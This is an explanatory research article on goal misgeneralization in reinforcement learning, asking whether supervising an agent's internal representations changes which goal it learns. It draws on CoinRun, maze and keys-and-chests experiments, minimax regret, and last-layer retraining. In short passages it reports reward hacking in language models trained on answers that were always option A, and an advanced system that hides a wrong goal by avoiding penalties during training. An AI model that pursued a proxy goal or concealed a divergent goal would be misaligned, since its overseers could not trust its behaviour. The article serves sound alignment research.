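# Does supervising an agent's internal representations change which goals it generalizes?

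## What representation supervision is and why reward may leave the goal undecided

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns its only reward by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they then moved the coin elsewhere, the agents mostly ran past it to the end of the level.

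The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, so their skills had carried over. The reward was also correct, since agents received it only for getting coins. But "get the coin" (the intended goal) and "get to the right-hand end" earned the same reward throughout training. The second is a proxy, a goal that coincides with the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. Representation supervision is one proposed way to favor the intended goal. Besides rewarding the agent's actions, the designer trains the activations in the middle of its network, for instance to encode the coin's position.

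During training, the network of such an agent looks roughly like this:

```
game screen → encoder → representation → action head → next move
                              └────────→ label head  → "coin at upper left"
```

The encoder turns the screen into the representation, a long list of numbers from which later layers compute everything else. A head is a small output module that reads the representation. The policy is the whole upper path, the function from what the agent observes to what it does. After training, the designer can delete the label head and the agent will act exactly as before. Real agents have more parts. The agent in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021) has a memory after the encoder and separate heads for choosing actions, estimating future reward, redrawing the input image and producing a short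 verbal explanation.

### Why equal rewards leave the goal open

Suppose one policy heads for the coin and another heads for the right-hand end. On the training levels, both make the same moves, receive the same screens as input and collect the same 10 points. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network using only these moves, screens and points, so it has no basis for favouring either policy, and more levels of the same kind would not provide one. Such training is called confounded because the intended feature (the coin) and the proxy (the right-hand end) always agree.

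Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, put the point formally. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal:

argmax V_proxy(π) ⊆ argmax V_intended(π)

Here V is the expected return of policy π on that level. Such a level never gives a training signal against pursuing the proxy perfectly.

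Reward can leave the goal undecided even if a few training levels distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. Suppose a share α of training levels does so, returns range from 0 to 1, and training stops at some policy within ε of the best average return. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most α on average, so training may stop there if α is no larger than ε. If that policy is then deployed where a share β of levels distinguishes the goals, and pursuing the proxy loses more than C on each of them, its average return falls more than βC short of the best. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training, which is within the tolerance, and more than 0.45 in deployment.

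This result shows what is possible, but it leaves open which of the near-optimal policies training will find. In CoinRun, moving the coin in just 2% of training levels helped a great deal. The outcome was worse in *Goal Misgeneralization*, where Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect apples in a grid world with monsters. The agent could pick up shields for protection but earned no reward for them. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of that time. In 200-step episodes, the agent kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. Its training data contained enough information to tell the two goals apart, but a policy that overvalued shields still scored well enough.

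If reward does not determine which goal an agent learns, the rest of the training setup does, including the architecture, the input format, the starting weights and the order of tasks. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy relies on simpler features or yields reward more often. For example, an agent can learn to run right without learning to detect a coin. The preference for simpler features is an instance of simplicity bias, which *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) defines as the tendency of deep networks to favour simple patterns over complex ones.

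It is hard to predict what a network will find simple. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually took the gem, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, reran the experiment in a smaller maze with over 1,000 agents and traced much of the effect to which of the image's three colour channels an agent had learned to use to detect the line. Given a green line and a yellow gem, some agents preferred the line and others the gem, although they differed only in random seed. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents in their own mazes usually favoured shape over colour. They also found that goals from a first stage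 of training persisted through a second stage with a different goal. Networks therefore have biases, but there is no general rule that they prefer colour or shape.

The same reward can also produce different policies in different language models. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained models on multiple-choice maths problems whose correct answer was always option A, so solving the problem and picking A earned the same reward. On a test with shuffled options, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A about 99% of the time and got 26% right, while a version trained with shuffled options got 67% right. Larger Qwen2.5 models trained with the answer always at A kept high accuracy.

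### Adding a second loss

Most forms of representation supervision fit one formula:

L = L_reward + λ · L_aux

L_reward is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, which training drives down as the agent earns more. L_aux is the auxiliary loss, for example the error in predicting the coin's position, and λ sets its weight. The parameters fall into three groups, and the two terms reach them differently:

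- The action head changes only in response to L_reward.
- The label head changes only in response to L_aux.
- The shared layers below both heads change in response to both, with gradient ∇L_reward + λ∇L_aux.

The supervision therefore affects the agent's behavior only through the shared layers. When λ is zero, this is plain reinforcement learning, and when λ is very large, the shared layers are trained to predict the label even when this lowers reward. If the designer stops the label head's gradient from reaching the shared layers, the label head becomes a probe, a small model used to test what the activations contain without changing them.

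Two networks with the same L_reward can differ on L_aux, and minimizing the sum then favours the one with the lower L_aux. This is the only reason to hope that supervision might affect the goal. But the preference applies to the shared layers, and the loss doesn't require the action head to use the same information as the label head.

This formula predates the concern about goals. Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, trained game-playing agents on a weighted sum of this kind to make them learn faster. One of the extra tasks was to predict the next reward from recent frames, and they used that prediction only to shape the shared features. On a set of 3D maze tasks, the agent learned about ten times faster than the baseline.

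L_aux can take several forms, and some methods do without a separate loss and intervene in the network directly. In CoinRun terms the main options are:

- Predicting a label: the representation must let a head report where the coin is.
- Learning from a better-informed teacher: a second agent sees the coin's exact coordinates, which are privileged information (available in training but not in use), and the first agent learns to match it from the screen alone.
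- Forcing information through named concepts: the action head receives only a few human-named quantities, such as the coin's position and the nearest enemy's, and nothing else from the screen.
- Penalizing reliance on a feature: the loss goes up when the agent's choices depend on the end wall.
- Acting on activations or gradients: the designer edits the internal signals during training, for example by removing the direction that encodes distance to the right-hand end.

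The teacher is perhaps the least intuitive of these. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) describes a well-known case from driving, where an agent that sees the true state of the scene teaches a student that sees only camera images. The teacher may also be the same network with a better prompt. *PR-OPD* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a language-model agent write itself a hint after each finished task and reread its own answers with the hint in view. It then trains the agent, without the hint, towards the activations it had with the hint. The loss is the formula above, with the distance between the two sets of activations as L_aux.

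### What counts as the agent's goal

Here, an agent's goal means what it competently brings about when its options conflict. Brown and Young measured goals this way by putting each agent in mazes with two objects, running 100 episodes per pair, and counting how often it reached each object first. Although training had never constrained these choices, a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. A behavioural goal can therefore be a useful summary of an agent's choices that also predicts what it will do in untested cases.

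The word "competently" excludes agents that simply stop working. When Shah and colleagues turned an agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they count as a failure of capability. They also require that the agent be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, so that failing to reach it isn't just a lack of skill. They don't require the agent to represent the goal internally or to have anything like a desire for it.

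*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a goal is a mental state that steers behaviour and combines flexibly with other goals and with new knowledge. By that standard, an agent that reliably fetches coins might have no goal. The safety worry is instead about a system that has the wrong goal, which could still behave well whenever doing so serves that goal, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, describe an extreme case in which two advanced systems act alike throughout training, although one does what its designers intend and the other has a different goal but is capable enough to avoid penalties.

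Watching behaviour for longer does not remove the gap. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments work in its training population. Some new patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two internal models of the disease fit everything the system has done, but they favour opposite treatments for these patients. Under the paper's assumptions, past behaviour can sometimes rule out choices in a new environment, but in this case it rules out neither treatment.

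A goal can be described at different levels of detail. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse in a maze wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to hunger. They argue that looking inside the system does not avoid this problem, because a search for inner goals must also assume some list of goals to look for, and they conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure. The same ambiguity arises in CoinRun, where "go to the end" could mean "keep moving right" or "reach the wall". Langosco and colleagues had to make the wall passable to distinguish the two, and the agent kept moving right. This objection is a serious one for broad claims about what an agent ultimately wants, but it matters much less for a comparison of two training methods, where the question is only whether the agent takes the coin or runs past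 it.

### Three claims to keep apart

A paper on representation supervision may show that the representation changed, that performance improved, or that the goal changed. Evidence for one of these changes is often weak evidence for the other two.

Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for the first two claims in *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents learn to predict a short text about their own situation: position, goal, subgoal, inventory, and whether the last action helped. Agents with this extra head beat an otherwise identical baseline on every task of medium difficulty, and probes much more easily recovered facts such as whether the target was in view. But none of the experiments separated the intended goal from a proxy, so they do not bear on the third claim. The results also give a reason not to guess. On two of the medium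 tasks, agents that predicted only the goal and subgoal did badly, while agents that predicted only their position and last action did well, so the benefit there did not come from supervising the part of the text that names the goal.

Changing a network's representations may leave most of its outputs unchanged. When Li and colleagues added the hint to their agent's prompt, the activations changed at more than 80% of the tokens in its answers, but the probability of the chosen token changed at fewer than a quarter of them. A network can also compute the right answer without acting on it. On about 29% of test questions in the study by Mishra and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached the correct number in its written reasoning but chose a wrong option, usually option A.

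Better performance is also ambiguous because a CoinRun agent that dies less often will bump into more coins, even if it ignores them. Conversely, a goal can change without affecting training performance, since both goals earn full reward under confounded training. The third claim therefore needs a separating test, in which the intended goal and the proxy require different behaviour.

Lampinen and colleagues ran such a test. In training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, and some agents also learned to predict explanations that mentioned only one of these features. In later tests, a different object was unique in each feature. Agents trained with explanations chose by the explained feature more than 85% of the time, whereas agents without them tended to choose by colour, even though the reward had been the same for all. Each condition had only three runs, which is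 few given how much Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents varied with the random seed. But choices followed the explanation for all three features, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

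## Building a test in which the intended goal and the proxy come apart

To separate the intended goal from a proxy, a designer lists the things that coincided with the goal in training, picks one as the suspected proxy, and makes levels in which pursuing the goal and pursuing the proxy require different moves. Everything else should stay the same so that the agent's skills still apply. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun, put the coin at the far right of every level, and tested whether agents could cope with unfamiliar layouts. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random reachable spot and left the obstacles, enemies and reward unchanged.

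### Four tests and what the agents did

CoinRun is one of four such tests in Langosco and colleagues' paper. All four use games from Procgen, a suite that generates levels automatically so that an agent can't succeed by memorising a few routes. The standard training run covered 100,000 levels and 200 million steps, and the researchers saw the same behaviour across ten random seeds.

| Environment | What coincided in training | What changed at test | What the agents did |
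|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin and the right-hand end | The coin lay in a random place | Mostly ran past the coin to the end |
| Maze I | The cheese and the upper right corner | The cheese lay in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Maze II | Yellow colour and the shape of a diagonal line | The maze held a yellow gem and a red line | Took the gem in 89% of 102 runs |
| Keys and chests | Gathering keys and opening chests, with two chests per key | There were two keys per chest | Gathered all the keys before opening the last chest |

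In Maze I, as in CoinRun, the test moves the rewarded object from its usual place. Moving the object would not work in Maze II, because the yellow line already appeared in random places during training. Instead, the designer splits the line's features between two new objects, a yellow gem and a line of another color, and the agent has to choose between them. The 89% figure excludes runs in which the agent could reach the gem only by going through the line. Whether taking the gem is a failure depends on what the designer meant, since "get yellow things" fits the training reward as well as "get lines" does. The designer of such a test should therefore say beforehand which feature is intended.

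In keys and chests, unlike the others, the proxy never matched the goal perfectly. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. When chests outnumber keys, collecting every key is close to the best plan. When keys outnumber chests, half the keys are useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

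Other tests replace a companion or hide an object. Shah and colleagues trained an agent beside an expert, then replaced the expert with a partner that went the wrong way. In Pong, a designer could hide the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball.

Failing a separating test shows that the agent isn't pursuing the intended goal, but not what it is pursuing instead. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues concluded that the agent's goal was "move right" because it continued through the passable end wall in all 114 runs that reached it. The network's critic, a separate head that estimates future reward and helps train the action head, had learned something different, since its estimate peaked just before the wall. Across 950 images, the estimate didn't discernibly depend on whether a coin was present.

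The action head and the critic read the same convolutional layers, but the action head had learned to move in a direction, while the critic had learned to value a place. Similarly, a label head could track the coin perfectly even if the action head in the same network doesn't use the coin's position.

### Telling a wrong goal from lost skill

An agent that rarely gets the coin may be heading somewhere else, or it may be dying on the way. Langosco and colleagues count these separately. They measure capability failures on levels like those in training, counting runs in which the agent dies or gets stuck without reaching the coin or the end. They measure goal failures on levels where the coin has been moved, counting runs in which the agent misses the coin but reaches the end. Brown and Young can make a similar split in their two-object mazes because they also record runs in which the agent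 reaches neither object.

Counting both outcomes on the same levels is more informative. Suppose an agent plays 1,000 test levels and dies in 150 of them. In 300 of the other 850, it takes the coin before reaching the end of the level, and in the remaining 550 it runs to the end without the coin.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coin rate over all levels | 300 / 1,000 | 30.0% |
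| Coin rate over competent runs | 300 / 850 | 35.3% |
| Wrong-goal rate over all levels | 550 / 1,000 | 55.0% |
| Wrong-goal rate over competent runs | 550 / 850 | 64.7% |

The 30% figure is the relevant one for someone who only needs coins. It falls both when the agent dies more often and when it ignores more coins, so it can't distinguish between the two. The 35.3% figure is a better measure of the agent's goal because it excludes deaths and describes what the agent does when it is able to finish a level.

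Now suppose the designer adds a label head and retrains. The new agent dies in only 50 levels and takes the coin in 335 of the other 950. Its coin rate over competent runs is still 35.3%, so there is no sign that its goal has changed. Its coin rate over all levels rose from 30% to 33.5% because it survives more often, and that rise could be mistaken for a small success for the method.

The competent-run rate also has a weakness, because deaths aren't random. An agent that turns back for a coin beside a monster may die because it went for the coin, and dropping that run understates the agent's interest in coins. Reporting a range would show how much this could matter. The true rate would be 45% (450 in 1,000) if all 150 deaths had interrupted a successful trip to the coin, and 30% if none had. Replays can narrow the range by identifying agents that had already run past an easy coin before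 they died, and so weren't going for it.

Neither rate corrects for coins hit by chance, which happens because coins often lie on the way to the end. Shah and colleagues checked for this by making the coin invisible. Their CoinRun agent, trained with the coin always at the end, earned almost the same reward, so its successes were mostly accidents. Langosco and colleagues used the same idea as a baseline and found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that couldn't see it would. In the worked example, if the agent passed through an invisible coin's position in 280 of its 850 competent runs, seeing the coin would account for only about 20 of the 300 successes. A designer can also reduce the problem by placing coins well off the direct route.

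With 850 runs of one trained network, the sampling error on the 35.3% is about three percentage points either way, but this doesn't include variation between networks trained the same way. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's colour and shape mazes, agents that differed only in random seed preferred different objects. Adding test levels would not measure this variation, so comparing two training methods requires several training runs of each.

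The agent must also have been able to pursue the intended goal in the test levels. Shah and colleagues provisionally count an agent as capable of a task if it can learn the task quickly compared with learning from scratch. In CoinRun, a designer could briefly train a copy of the agent on levels with moved coins. If the copy soon learns to collect them, the original had most of the necessary skill and was using it to pursue a different goal.

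Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal criterion. They compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent took. One is a mixture of policies that each seek some goal, and the other is a mixture of "devices", simple policies that only react to the cell in front of them. Goal misgeneralization requires low test reward and

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

on average over the agent's paths. They tried this in a 20-by-20 grid on paths they had generated to imitate each kind of failure. For paths that went straight to the goal's old position, the negative log-probability was 14.1 under the goal-seeking mixture and 30 under the device mixture, which makes the goal-seeking explanation millions of times more likely. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the figures were 72 and 69, slightly in favour of the device. The criterion sorted the cases correctly, but the calculation quickly becomes intractable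 in larger environments.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this definition also doesn't specify what counts as low reward. For CoinRun, it would be enough to compare an agent's coin rate with the rates of two other agents, one that can't see the coin and one trained with coins in random places. An agent with a rate near the first is ignoring the coin, and the distance to the second shows how much a new method could improve.

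### The main rival: changing the training levels

A designer who can build levels that separate the intended goal from the proxy can also train the agent on them. Langosco and colleagues varied the share of CoinRun training levels with a randomly placed coin between 0 and 20%. Randomizing 2% of levels cut goal failures to roughly a third of their original frequency, and larger shares reduced them further. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere in it. Longer training episodes similarly helped their shield-gathering agents: those trained for 100 steps per episode instead of 25 experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

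The proxy was harder to eliminate in Maze I. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the upper right corner, agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

The share of separating levels needed to stop agents from following the proxy varies between environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three mazes modelled on these tests, each on a 13-by-13 grid. In the corner maze, the cheese usually lies in the top left corner, and in the dish maze it usually lies on a dish. The keys and chests maze has 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in separating ones. With a fixed mix of levels, agents in the corner maze and in keys and chests followed the proxy until about 10% of training levels were separating, whereas about 1% was enough in the dish maze. The agents that failed had kept their skills, since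 they did well on ordinary levels and also did well on separating levels when the researchers scored them on the proxy.

Training for longer on the same mix helped only a little. In the dish maze, 1.5 billion steps on a mix with very few levels that separate the goal from the proxy helped less than 200 million steps with most versions of the paper's method, minimax regret.

Minimax regret lets an adversary choose the levels, so the designer doesn't have to guess the right share. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is how far it falls short of the best possible return there:

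G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

V is the expected return under the intended goal. For a mix of levels Λ, G(π; Λ) is the average regret. The method looks for the policy that does best on whichever mix is worst for it:

min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ)

The main theorem is that a policy within ε of this minimum is also within ε of the best possible return in deployment, provided that the deployment levels are among those the adversary can choose. This holds because the policy can observe which level it is in, so a single policy can act optimally on every level and have no regret on any of them. The minimum is therefore zero. A policy within ε of it has regret of at most ε on the worst mix, and hence on every other mix.

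In the earlier numerical example, the policy that pursued the proxy survived training because only 1% of the levels were separating. An adversary could choose only separating levels, where the same policy's regret exceeds 0.5, far above the tolerance of 0.02. If the agent sees only part of the level, the guarantee has an extra error term, because there may be no single policy that is best in all the levels the agent can't tell apart.

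The adversary should search for levels with high regret rather than low return, because one that seeks low returns will pick mazes in which walls cut off the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a low-return adversary in the corner maze, and for most training mixes about 80% of its stored levels were unsolvable. The agents didn't learn even the ordinary levels. An unsolvable level has zero regret, since no policy could have done better, so a search for high regret does not favor it.

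The paper tests two practical algorithms that only approximate this adversary. PLR⊥ stores levels on which the agent's estimated regret is high and trains the agent on them again. ACCEL also makes small edits to the stored levels, such as adding a wall. With 1% separating levels in the corner maze, both algorithms produced agents that went for the cheese, which training on the fixed mix had failed to do. The best combination, ACCEL with exact regret values, produced agents that pursued the intended goal in all three mazes at every positive share of separating levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

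Exact regret values come from a program that solves each maze, but few real tasks have such a program. The practical estimate subtracts the agent's current average return on a level from the best return it has ever had there. In keys and chests, agents seldom got a high return on the separating levels, so the best recorded return was too low and the estimated regret was too small. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than the fixed mix. The algorithms also took nearly twice as long to run. When the training mix contained no separating levels, they helped only if ACCEL's edits could create some.

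The method is attractive because the designer does not have to know what the proxy is or which levels expose it. It assumes that the agent can train on the levels the adversary finds that separate the intended goal from the proxy, and that the reward on those levels is correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state both assumptions and note that reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases.

### Separating levels without rewards

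Aligned AI, a British company, reports a method that does not need the second assumption. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent called ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"), which first trained with rewards on ordinary levels. It then explored 50 levels with relocated coins, mostly by moving right, and stored the images from the first 50 time steps of each. These images, which came without reward information, were the unlabelled data.

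The algorithm compared them with the rewarded training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person looked at a typical high-scoring image for each and chose the coin function. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen function instead of the game's reward.

On 50,000 fresh test levels, the agents collected the coin this often:

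- a simple policy that only moves or jumps to the right: 55.5%
- an ordinary trained agent: 59.1%
- ACE without the human choice, pursuing both candidates at once: 65.4%
- ACE with the human choice: 71.7%

The first figure, 59.1%, shows why a test needs a reference value. A policy that ignores coins does nearly as well, but without that comparison, 59.1% could suggest that the agent usually pursues them.

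ACE's gain of 12.6 points over the ordinary agent is evidence of a change, and in one level the ACE agent jumps back for a coin that the ordinary agent leaves behind. But Armstrong and colleagues don't report deaths separately, so a competent-run rate isn't available. They also don't compare ACE with an agent that received true rewards on the same levels, which would show how much of the remaining 28% is due to a lack of skill. The paper doesn't explain how the proprietary algorithm produces the two candidates. Kahn (2023) reported the result in *Fortune* as the company's own claim and said a patent was pending.

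### When to turn to representation supervision

If a designer can build levels that separate the intended goal from the proxy, and can reward the agent correctly on them, training on those levels is the natural first choice. It acts on the behaviour directly, and in CoinRun a small share of such levels had a large effect. Representation supervision becomes more attractive when the designer can't build these levels or can't reward the agent correctly on them.

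The agent may be unable to train in situations that separate the intended goal from the proxy, because they are dangerous, expensive to stage or impossible to simulate. Pictures of them may still exist, and a person can mark the coin in a picture of a level that nobody can play. In other cases the agent can train in these situations, but the reward is unreliable. Someone who can't score a long episode correctly may still be able to point to the object the agent should pursue.

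Unlike minimax regret, representation supervision requires a designer who can name the intended feature and label it. The labels must also separate that feature from the proxy. If the coin is against the end wall in every labelled screen, a label head can predict the coin's position by finding the wall, so the label is as confounded as the reward. Labelling even a few screens with the coin elsewhere would remove that ambiguity, although the label head might still learn to track the wall if such screens are rare enough.

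When those screens come from playable levels, a fair test compares the supervised agent with one trained on the same levels using only reward. Otherwise, the benefit may come mostly from the extra levels rather than from supervising the representation. The designer also needs to hold back some separating levels until the end. If the weight λ is chosen using results on the separating test, that test has helped select the goal, and fresh levels are needed to check whether the agent learned it.

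## Finding out whether the agent lacks the intended concept or does not use it

An agent that runs past the coin may not represent the coin at all, or it may represent the coin's position but give it too little weight in later layers. The two faults produce the same behavior on a separating test but need different remedies, so a designer should find out which one the agent has before adding supervision.

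A simplified action head shows the difference. Let c be +1 if the coin is to the agent's right and −1 if it is to the left, and let w be the same for the end wall. Suppose the representation contains both numbers and the action head computes

score for moving right = a·c + b·w

The agent moves right if the score is positive. On ordinary CoinRun levels c and w are always equal, so the score is (a + b)·w, and reward doesn't depend on how a given total is split between a and b. An agent with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9 plays perfectly in training. On a test level with the coin behind it, its score is −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8, so it keeps running right to the wall. Raising a above b would fix this agent without changing the encoder.

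If the representation doesn't contain c, changing a achieves nothing. The designer has to change the encoder, for instance by adding a label head that predicts the coin's position. But the same label head may have almost no effect on an agent that already encodes the coin. The head can reach a low loss by reading c from the existing representation, so the shared layers receive little gradient from L_aux and the action head keeps roughly the same a and b.

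### A CoinRun agent whose features seem to lack the coin

The main evidence for a missing concept in CoinRun comes from an experiment on asking for help. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a weak agent on ordinary levels and an expert on levels with the coin in random places. They ran the weak agent on the random-coin levels and let it hand individual moves to the expert. Asking for help whenever it was unsure of its next move worked less well than asking at random moments, and most of the requests it made when unsure came at the far wall, after it had passed the coin.

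Two help-seeking policies were trained directly on levels with moved coins to find out how well such a policy could do. At each step, each policy chose between the weak agent's move and the expert's. The policy that received the raw screen asked for help 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and 0% when it was absent. The policy that received the weak agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It tended to ask near ledges. Many coins in these levels lay on ledges, so this strategy works well even for a policy that can't detect coins.

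Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's representation doesn't capture the coin at all, and the critic in Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent was similarly insensitive to the coin. But Trinh and colleagues' experiment supports a narrower claim, that the coin was much harder to use from the agent's late features than from the screen. They didn't train a probe to predict the coin's position, and a help-seeking policy is a poor substitute for one because it is trained to earn reward. The ledge strategy already earned a lot of reward, since both policies beat every other help-seeking method in the paper, so a faint coin signal might have added too little for training to pick it up. The paper also describes its features as coming from the agent's penultimate layer, so earlier layers could still hold the coin's position.

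### A maze agent that tracks the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. In training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the corner and sometimes to the cheese.

About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that works like a rough map of the maze. By looking at these maps, Mini and colleagues identified 11 channels whose activations followed the cheese when they moved it. To test whether the agent's choices depended on these channels, they copied the channels' values from a run on a second maze into the agent's run on the first. This changed the agent's preferred action at the fork between cheese and corner in 40% of 200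 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

The 11% control result shows that the channels also carry some information about other things. Even a perfect swap would often leave the agent's choice unchanged, because the old and new cheese positions may lie in the same direction from the fork, or the agent may be heading for the corner in either case. The 40% is therefore not necessarily low for channels that track the cheese.

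Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent by setting one of 32,768 activations to a large positive value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze, but it ignored some target squares, especially those far from the route to the top right corner. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average probability per step of taking the direct path to the chosen square was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11 channels edited. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also encode the cheese's position.

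This agent has the concept and uses it, but not consistently. In about 5,000 mazes with a fork, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A model given only three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, predicted the agent's choice with 82.4% accuracy. Straight-line distance mattered even after allowing for the number of steps, which suggests that cheese has more influence when it is nearby on the screen. In the simplified action head, the weight a would shrink with distance. Training the network to predict where the cheese is would mostly teach it something it already encodes.

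### Retraining only the last layer

Image classifiers allow a more controlled comparison because researchers can vary how often the shortcut matches the correct answer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used the Waterbirds dataset, in which a network must tell waterbirds from landbirds and the background is a shortcut. They trained networks with different shares of birds on the matching background, then measured accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background had the lowest accuracy, and on images of birds against plain grey.

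| Training birds on the matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any images of birds on the wrong background could recognize birds almost as well as the other networks once the background was removed. It had learned the features needed to recognize birds, but the background overrode them when it was present.

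These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An agent that learns CoinRun from scratch has no such source of features. But Kirichenko and colleagues found much the same in smaller networks without this pretraining. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a picture that was harder to classify in its bottom half. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks relied on it completely and scored 0% on the worst group of test images. A new linear classifier trained on their frozen features could still identify the bottom half accurately if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck, which are much harder to tell apart. When the digit matched the label in only 99% of training images, a classifier trained on the features could identify cars and trucks accurately too.

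This may explain why CoinRun and the maze gave different results. The coin is small and was always at the end of the level in training, so CoinRun resembles the case of a hard feature and a perfect shortcut. The cheese moved around within its 5-by-5 region, so detecting it helped somewhat even in training. This explanation is still a guess, because the two games differ in many other ways. A designer could test it by probing CoinRun agents trained on different proportions of levels with moved coins.

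If a network already has the features, retraining its last layer may be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced each network's final layer with one trained on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group, and left the rest frozen. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, and from 46.9% to 88.3% on a task of recognizing blond hair, in which gender was the shortcut. The leading alternative, which trains the whole network and needs group labels for all the training data, scored 91.4% and 88.9%.

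Retraining the last layer helped less with networks that classify objects by texture instead of shape. When an image's texture and shape indicated different objects, a standard network classified it by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining only the last layer on images without the usual textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images gave 81.4%. Much of the preference for texture therefore came from the network's features rather than its last layer.

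The balanced data seems to matter more than the retraining. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) controlled the balance of groups in both stages of training in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Retraining the last layer helped only when its data was better balanced than the original training data, and it then performed about as well as training the whole network with the same balance. Retraining a CoinRun agent's action head on more levels with the coin at the end should therefore do nothing. The designer still needs levels that separate the coin from the end, though perhaps far fewer, since only one layer has to learn from them.

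Better accuracy also doesn't prove that the shortcut is gone. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases had a coloured patch stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant ones did. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%. The new layer gave zero weight to 96% of the features. Some of those it kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. A last layer can only change the weight of such a mixed feature, so separating its two parts would require changing the encoder. Le and colleagues inferred what the features responded to from maps of where each was active in a few images,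 and they warn that such maps may be inaccurate.

The same procedure would work as a test for agents. The designer freezes everything below the action head, retrains the head on some separating levels, and measures the coin rate over competent runs on new separating levels. A large rise would show that the coin's position was already available in the frozen layers. A rate that stays low is harder to interpret than it would be for a classifier, whose last layer only has to identify the bird. An action head has to turn the coin's position into a route past walls and enemies, and one layer may be unable to do that even with perfect information about the coin.

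### Probing for the intended feature

A probe tests for the feature directly. The designer trains the probe to predict the coin's position from activations saved on many levels, then scores it on levels held out of training. Holding out random frames isn't enough, because neighbouring frames from the same level are almost identical.

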